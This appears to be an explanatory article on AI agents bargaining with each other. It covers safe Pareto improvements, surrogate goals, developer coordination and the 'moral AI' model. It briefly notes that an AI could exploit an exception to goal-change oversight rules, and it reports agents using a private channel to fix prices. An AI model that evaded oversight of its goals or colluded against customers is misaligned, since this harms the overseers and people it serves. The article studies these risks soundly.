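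They also tested other schemes on random two-player games of seven sizes, with 50,000 games of each size. Payments between the players made safe Pareto improvements available in many more games and made the gains larger. But payments also create more ways to divide the gain, which made it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt. As Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest, an agent can avoid this dispute by accepting any improvement the other side proposes, though it may then get a small share of the gain.

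### What could stop agents from agreeing?

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, published an agenda for this subject in 2026. The center expects that advanced AI systems would probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but worries that early systems or their developers could rule them out by mistake.

The group plans to test whether current models recommend irrevocable commitments without considering safer alternatives, and whether they suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one would clearly help. It will also test whether models understand the concept, reason about it correctly, avoid overconfidence about unsettled questions, and look for relevant information before a high-stakes decision. The tests will start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents. The group also wants to see whether giving a model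 good material on the subject is enough to improve its choices.

They have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these concepts, but describe this evidence as anecdotal. They expect clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of bargaining situations, and are unsure how much they can learn about future models by testing current ones. Attempts to correct the failures could also backfire, for example by making models delay commitments that would have helped.

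An agent might refuse a safe Pareto improvement for three reasons, even if every agent would gain from it. The other side might accept the improvement and then demand more because failure has become less harmful. The other side might also stay out and demand more from agents that take part. Finally, the two sides might insist on different improvements.

A fallback worth 1 in Chicken illustrates the first problem. Going straight then earns 1 against a driver who goes straight, the same as swerving would, and 4 against a driver who swerves, where swerving would earn 3. A driver who can count on the fallback therefore loses nothing by always going straight. The agenda acknowledges that one of the algorithms in DiGiovanni and colleagues' paper needs revision because it offers its fallback unconditionally. An agent could instead offer the fallback only to opponents that demand no more than they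 would without it.

The agenda distinguishes two ways to define "no more". Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its opponent takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demands it would have made had it known beforehand that the opponent would not take part. Suppose a driver expects everyone to have bumpers and so decides to go straight 70 percent of the time instead of 50, whether or not the opponent has them. This satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. If the opponent has refused bumpers and swerves half the time, the chance of a real crash rises from 25 to 35 percent. The researchers have not settled which condition agents would require.

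Verification is another obstacle, because to check either condition, an opponent has to know what the agent would have demanded in a situation that never occurred. It may be easier to verify that a developer has given an agent a surrogate goal and let that agent do all the bargaining. This may work only if the developer adds the goal before making any other bargaining commitments, because an agent that doesn't care about the harmless threats has less reason to keep its demands moderate.

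Ordinary safety rules could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose a developer forbids its AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war made it impossible to contact any human, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal even if doing so would limit the damage. The agenda suggests an exception for this case, but it may be hard to write safely, since an AI that wanted to change its goals for other reasons could try to use it.

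These methods reduce the need to forecast demands, but they still require credible commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that the transparency needed for cooperative commitments can also make aggressive ones more credible, and so more attractive. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* examines a less demanding kind of commitment, where the other side can verify only afterwards whether someone kept a promise.

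### Training and instructing one agent

A developer can change its own agent without anyone's agreement, but it then has to predict how opponents will respond. Suppose an agent is dividing $100 with opponents that demand $70. If it accepts, it gets $30. If it has a reputation for refusing demands above $60, some opponents will lower their demand to $60, and the agent will get $40 from them and nothing from the rest. Refusing earns more than accepting only if more than three quarters of these opponents lower their demand.

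Instructions are the easiest way to change an agent, but their effect varies. In its experiment with teams of agents building a computer game, Anthropic compared three prompts. The first told the agents to form teams and work together. The second specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompts "did not make much difference", and all three produced bad games that ran too fast for people and had baffling interfaces. But the model's generation greatly affected how the agents worked together.

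These agents shared a goal, so the result is only indirect evidence about bargaining. But instructions to bargain hard also made little difference in Anthropic's market for employees' belongings. Bergemann and colleagues' agents, by contrast, almost always obeyed their exact price limits. A developer can probably rely more on an instruction that the agent can check against each offer, such as a price limit, than on a general description of how to behave.

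If the choice of model matters more than the prompt, a company that builds agents on somebody else's model has limited control. It can switch models, but it then has to test the new agent from the beginning, because models can behave differently in the same situation, as Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 did in the translation conflict. Anthropic also warns that agents do not necessarily coordinate well just because they are more intelligent or because each behaves well individually. It calls for training environments that put social pressure on agents, and for social and computing systems redesigned for them.

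### Shared norms and the rules of the market

Developers could also publish norms for how their agents bargain. DiGiovanni mentions including strong norms of impartiality in a model specification (the document in which a developer describes how its model should behave), provided that outsiders can audit it. This would be a partial commitment, because it would limit the agent's demands without setting them exactly.

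Such norms have to be quite specific to prevent a clash. Nash's bargaining solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's are both symmetrical, so Alice and Bob could both follow a norm of symmetry and still clash. A norm of using one particular solution would prevent this, but Alice and Bob would disagree about which one to use.

The owner of a platform can impose rules without waiting for the agents' developers to agree. But choosing better rules may require predicting how the agents will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who can either let two players play Chicken or give each a fixed sum. A sum of 2.2 each leaves both players better off than the mixed equilibrium would, but leaves one worse off than if they had coordinated on an equilibrium that gave that player 4. Adding 1 to every payoff in Chicken is safer, because it helps both players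 as long as they play the new game the same way as the original.

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a service to which agents can submit their choices. Agents that use it are guaranteed to do at least as well as if they had all made their submitted choices directly. With two players, an agent never does worse by submitting a choice than by making it directly. In Chicken, such a service could make both drivers swerve when both ask to go straight. Both drivers would then do best to ask to go straight, and each would get 3.

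That is better than the old average of 2, but a driver whose opponent had always swerved would see its payoff fall from 4 to 3, because the opponent could now safely ask to go straight. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it compares outcomes for the same submitted choices, and the service changes which choices agents want to submit. Developers whose agents are winning might therefore not join voluntarily, though a platform can require everyone to use the service.

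Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on common procedures, which might prevent failures such as the flood of job requests, but its effect would depend on the agents' goals. A private message channel helped the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game fix prices, so a platform owner has to predict whether agents will use a forum to share resources fairly or to exploit customers.

### When others can see that an agent will cooperate

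Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model what happens if people can choose an AI agent that cannot defect. Pairs of strangers play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each person chooses either this "moral AI" or an agent that leaves them free to cooperate or defect. Both see which kind of agent the other chose before they act. Some people are selfish. Others, called conditional cooperators, get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation but don't want to be exploited. Nobody can tell the two types apart.

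Suppose the payoffs are those in the first section and mutual cooperation is worth an extra 2 to conditional cooperators. Without AI, they are willing to cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. With moral AI, some cooperation becomes possible once they make up more than a quarter. If they make up 40 percent, half of them choose moral AI. The other half remain free to choose their own actions, but cooperate when they meet someone who uses moral AI because they know that person will cooperate too.

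Moral AI makes cooperation possible, but selfish people also meet its users and take advantage of them. Selfish people average a payoff of 1.4, compared with 1 for conditional cooperators, not counting the extra satisfaction. Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher payoffs gradually becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls towards one quarter and the use of moral AI falls towards zero.

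Making the restriction less visible and making it less reliable have opposite effects on how long people keep using moral AI. If people can see each other's choice of agent only 80 percent of the time, moral AI is less useful as a commitment, and people stop using it when the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 31 percent. If the choice is always visible but the restriction fails 5 percent of the time, users can occasionally defect, which makes moral AI slightly more attractive, so they keep using it until the share falls to about 24 percent.

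The result changes if people can refuse to deal with each other. In one equilibrium, everyone uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't, so selfish people gain no advantage. But other equilibria still favour selfish people. A platform owner who introduces a right to refuse would therefore have to forecast which equilibrium users will reach, or coordinate them on the first one.

The model is a warning about one design rather than a forecast for cooperative AI in general. It assumes that payoffs from these encounters change how common each type of person is, but that change could take a very long time or be outweighed by other influences. Its moral AI also cooperates even with opponents that are visibly free to defect. The programs in the fourth section cooperate only when they have reason to expect cooperation in return, so they would be much harder to exploit.

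Today's agents may not meet the model's requirements. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent Protocol, a standard under which agents publish a card listing details such as their provider, version and capabilities. The card does not certify that an agent cannot defect.

### The developers' own game

Developers also have to consider each other. Suppose an agent and its opponent in Chicken each go straight half the time and average 2 each. If the agent's developer publicly and irrevocably commits it to going straight 51 percent of the time, a rational opponent will always swerve, and the agent will average 3.51. A rival developer has the same incentive. If both make their agents go straight every time, hoping that the other will swerve, both get 0. Hadfield and Koh fear this kind of race towards stubborn bargainers.

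The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that developers are better placed than their agents to prevent such a clash. One reason is that more capable agents may not be able to avoid it through reasoning alone, because choosing between bargaining solutions is itself a bargaining problem, as it was for Alice and Bob.

Developers, by contrast, may not yet know which solution would favour them. Suppose each developer thinks its agent is equally likely to end up in Alice's position or Bob's. Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's both divide the whole resource between the two, so the agent's average share would be one half under either. The developers then have little reason to disagree, and good reason to agree on either solution, because a clash would leave both with nothing.

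Human limitations may help too. People tend to care more about avoiding a loss than making an equal gain, and they may not react in proportion to very large stakes. Both tendencies could make developers more eager to avoid a catastrophe than to fight for a larger share. Developers also share an evolutionary history and, increasingly, a culture, while agents trained by different companies may have less in common.

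Experiments with people suggest how groups that develop separately can end up with different norms. In one set of studies, university students usually offered between 42 and 48 percent of the money in the ultimatum game, while average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. Most studies of play between cultures have also found that people cooperate less with players from another culture than with players from their own. This is weak evidence that different norms reduce cooperation, because people may simply distrust outsiders.

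The case for relying on developers has weaknesses. Their ignorance about their customers stops helping once they learn more. A company that learns that most of its customers are buyers, for example, will prefer rules that favour buyers. Developers also have to notice the problem, and they may not do so until their agents have already clashed.

Even developers who understand the problem could fail to coordinate. If one developer is clearly ahead and commits to a standard, the others do best to adopt it. In a close race, each may choose a standard before seeing the others' choices. If developers keep releasing new versions, one may tolerate some failed bargains now in the hope that its rivals will eventually accept its preferred standard.

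Developers can make their separate systems compatible or build one system together. To make their systems compatible, they could agree on a procedure for high-stakes negotiations, common guidelines for agents, or common instructions for the people who train them. A joint system would remove the bargaining between agents, but the developers would have to agree on its goals and share control of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk prefers a joint system on altruistic grounds but suspects that developers may find compatible systems easier to arrange. Antitrust law could limit either kind of agreement.

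Some agreements between developers would hold without enforcement, while others would need inspectors or penalties. If two developers agree that their agents will obey a traffic light in Chicken, neither gains by secretly building an agent that ignores it. If they agree instead that both agents will always swerve, each would get 3 instead of an average of 2.5, but either developer could get 4 by secretly making its agent go straight.

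An agent that accepts every offer would avoid all this, but opponents would exploit it. Using the same training method isn't enough either, because random differences at the start of training can lead agents to bargain in incompatible ways. Developers would therefore need to test their agents against each other before release, perhaps in tournaments between laboratories.

Regulators could require each new agent to pass a test against those already in use. Later developers would then have to adapt to the first developer's standard, so nobody would need to forecast which standard they would choose. But the first developer could pick the standard that suited it best, which would give every company a reason to release its agent as early as possible.
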